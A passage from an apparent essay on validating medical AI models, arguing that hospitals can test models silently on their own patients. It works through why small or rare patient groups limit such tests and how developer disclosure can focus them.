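The best alternative to disclosure may be for each hospital to test a model on its own patients. Even a perfect description of the training population is not enough to predict how a model will perform with a particular hospital's equipment, staff and records. Both versions of Epic's sepsis model, for example, performed differently at different hospitals. A local test measures these effects directly and can reveal failures the developer never looked for, without requiring the developer to give up any secrets. Hospitals can run the model silently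 at first, comparing its predictions with patient outcomes before showing any predictions to doctors.

Records of a tool in use can be just as revealing. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare trial in which AI helped decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinician review. The public learned this only because the government kept records and a campaign group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, sued to obtain them.

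Local testing is again limited by the number of patients. To estimate the screening program's sensitivity in group B to within five percentage points, a hospital would need about 370 people from B with the disease. Suppose it screens 20,000 people a year and 10% have the disease. If half its patients belong to B, it would have enough cases in less than five months. If 5% do, it would need nearly four years, during which the program would miss about 40 cases in B each year. Local testing therefore works well only for groups that are common at a hospital, and the rare groups are also likely to be scarce in the training data.

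A small hospital might not see enough cases from any group or have a statistician to analyze them. Hospitals could pool their results, but they would need to agree on definitions and record the same traits. Each hospital would also need to confirm who was really ill, or it would repeat any label bias in its own records.

Disclosure can make these tests cheaper by helping hospitals decide which patients to focus on. A committee that knows the screening program does badly in group B can test mainly on scans from that group, or decline to buy the program and skip the test. Without that information, it might spend the same money confirming that the program works well for group A.
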